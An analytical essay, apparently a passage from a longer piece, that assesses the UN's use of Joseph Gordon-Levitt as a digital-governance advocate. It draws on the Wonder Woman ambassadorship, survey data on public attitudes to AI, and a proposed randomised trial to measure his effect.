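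Her method is also hard to copy because she had a specific request, a government that could act on it, and a deadline the government cared about.

On 21 October 2016 the UN made Wonder Woman, a comic-book character, its honorary ambassador for the empowerment of women and girls. UN staff protested silently at the ceremony, as the Los Angeles Times' *Wonder Woman’s tenure as U.N. ambassador comes to an end* (2016) reported. Nearly 45,000 people signed a petition against choosing a fictional character with "an overtly sexualized image". Weeks before the appointment, the UN had passed over seven women for Secretary-General.

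Wonder Woman's honorary UN ambassadorship ended on 16 December, after eight weeks. A UN official told NPR that this had always been the plan (*Wonder Woman's U.N. Job Comes To An End*, 2016). In October, however, another official had told NPR that the character's owner, DC Comics, had "committed to a year", and CBS News' *Wonder Woman dumped as honorary U.N. ambassador* also described a yearlong campaign. The UN announced the end date only after a reporter called to ask.

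The official still considered the campaign a success because it had reached people the UN would otherwise have missed. DC, which was promoting a Wonder Woman film at the time, said it was extremely pleased with the awareness the partnership had raised. Neither gave a figure for how many people had learned about the UN's goal on gender equality, and many of those the campaign reached presumably learned only about the row.

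Gordon-Levitt's appointment has caused no such protest, and he can at least answer questions. But he too has a forthcoming film about the subject he is promoting, and the UN could repeat the mistake of counting publicity for him as evidence that people understand digital governance.

### What do people already know?

Many people in rich countries are already worried about AI. In June 2025 the Pew Research Center found that 50 per cent of American adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, and 10 per cent were more excited than concerned. In an earlier survey, 58 per cent feared that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI, and 21 per cent feared that it would go too far.

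People in some countries have heard much less about AI than people in others. In a spring 2025 Pew survey of 25 countries, about half of adults in the United States, Japan, France and Germany said they had heard a lot about AI, compared with 14 per cent in India and 12 per cent in Kenya, where the Internet Governance Forum meets this December. An advocate could therefore do more good in Nairobi than in New York, if Kenyans know who he is.

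People may have heard of AI without understanding it. In a British survey published in 2025 by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, 93 per cent of people had heard of driverless cars, but only 18 per cent knew that governments could use AI to assess claims for welfare benefits. Seventy-two per cent said that laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI.

The Future of Life Institute (2025) asked American adults whom they trusted for guidance on AI safety. A fifth trusted nobody. The rest chose sources including university researchers, independent technology journalists and international bodies, so a UN title may help Gordon-Levitt a little. People who knew more about AI also supported regulating it more strongly. But the institute campaigns for such regulation, and its survey doesn't show that teaching people about AI would change their views. *Trust,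 Experience, and Innovation* (Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen, 2025) found that concern also varied with gender, trust in science and experience of using chatbots.

Nobody seems to have asked a representative sample of the public whether they have heard of the IGF, or of the UN's panel and Dialogue on AI. Without such a survey, the UN has no baseline for measuring any change that Gordon-Levitt makes. I guess that very few people have heard of them. Eileen Yam of Pew told 80,000 Hours that much of the debate about AI takes place in elite circles, and the IGF is a small part of that debate.

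### Why AI may be different

The research on celebrities mostly concerns simple messages, such as that a vaccine is free. Whether chatbots make people lonely is harder to explain, because it depends on who uses them and how, and researchers still disagree. Gordon-Levitt could hold people's attention while teaching them something false, such as his claim that AI companies use the same algorithms as social media.

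Successful campaigns also tend to give people one thing to do. After Jolie's article, British women with a family history of breast cancer could ask their doctors for a referral, and referrals to genetics services more than doubled, according to the Genomics Education Programme's *Genomics and the ‘Angelina Jolie effect’*. *The Angelina Jolie effect* reports that referrals for other inherited cancers did not rise substantially, so her story probably contributed to the increase. "Human-centric digital governance" gives people nothing comparable to ask for. Gordon-Levitt could suggest something specific, such as attending a local forum or asking a legislator to support a particular rule. Conservatives in the Engagious groups were more receptive to specific measures than to "more regulation", but an advocate who must respect the UN's impartiality can't recommend such measures as freely as a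 campaigner.

Many Americans and Europeans are already worried, so he may not be able to worry them much more. That could be an advantage if he spends his time explaining what governments can do about their worries. His profession may also help. In the wildlife experiment, people were more willing to click when they thought the celebrity knew the subject, and an actor plausibly knows something about AI in film-making.

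### How the UN could measure his effect

Surveying an audience that came to hear Gordon-Levitt could easily mislead the UN about his effect. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a similar survey by the organisers of a talk at Harvard. The audience's median estimate of the risk that AI developed unimpeded would cause an existential catastrophe rose from 50 to 70 per cent. But these people had chosen to attend, and there was no comparison group.

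A randomised trial would be better. A survey company could recruit people in several countries, including Kenya, and randomly assign each person to watch one of three short videos. In the first, Gordon-Levitt would explain digital governance. In the second, an unknown presenter would read the same script, and the third would be about something else. The difference between the first and third groups would show what people learn from his video, and the difference between the first and second would show what his fame adds.

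Everyone would answer the same factual questions before the video, right after it and two months later. They might have to say whether the IGF can make binding rules, or how a particular AI company makes money. The questions should include points Gordon-Levitt has got wrong, so that the researchers could tell whether people learn his mistakes. At the end, everyone could get a link to their local forum, and the researchers could record who uses it.

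Researchers have already used parts of this design in studies about AI. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) recorded people's beliefs, showed a randomly chosen group a warning about persuasive chatbots, and asked everyone again after they had talked to a chatbot. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) gave people different reading packets, including one full of alarming articles to check that the survey could detect a change. The UN should include the same kind of check. Otherwise, if its survey found no change, it couldn't tell whether the video had no effect or the survey had missed it.

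The number of people needed depends on how small a change the UN wants to detect. Suppose a share p₁ of the comparison group answers a question correctly and a share p₂ of the group that watched Gordon-Levitt does. The standard formula for the number of people in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false positive to 5 per cent, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real change. The last column assumes that a quarter of people drop out before the final survey.

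| Correct answers rise from 50% to | People needed in each group | People to recruit for three groups |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 384 | About 1,500 |
| 55% | 1,560 | About 6,200 |
| 52.5% | 6,264 | About 25,000 |

The middle row seems a sensible target. Assuming the survey company charged $4 a person, recruitment would cost about $25,000. A trial that size would probably miss an effect as small as the one in Indonesia, but the UN might reasonably decide that such a small effect doesn't matter much. Asking several questions and adjusting for people's earlier answers would make the trial more sensitive.

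This trial would measure how watching him affects people, but not whether they would choose to watch. To learn about his reach, the UN could randomly choose which of the national and regional forums that want a visit he goes to first, as the Indonesian researchers did with the timing of posts. But people at the same forum tend to be alike, so each extra person surveyed there adds less information. With 40 people surveyed per forum and a modest correlation of 0.05 between them, detecting the same five-point change would take about 230 forums. Fewer than that exist, so the UN would do better to use the visits to measure bigger and simpler outcomes, such as how many new people turn up and whether they come back the following year.
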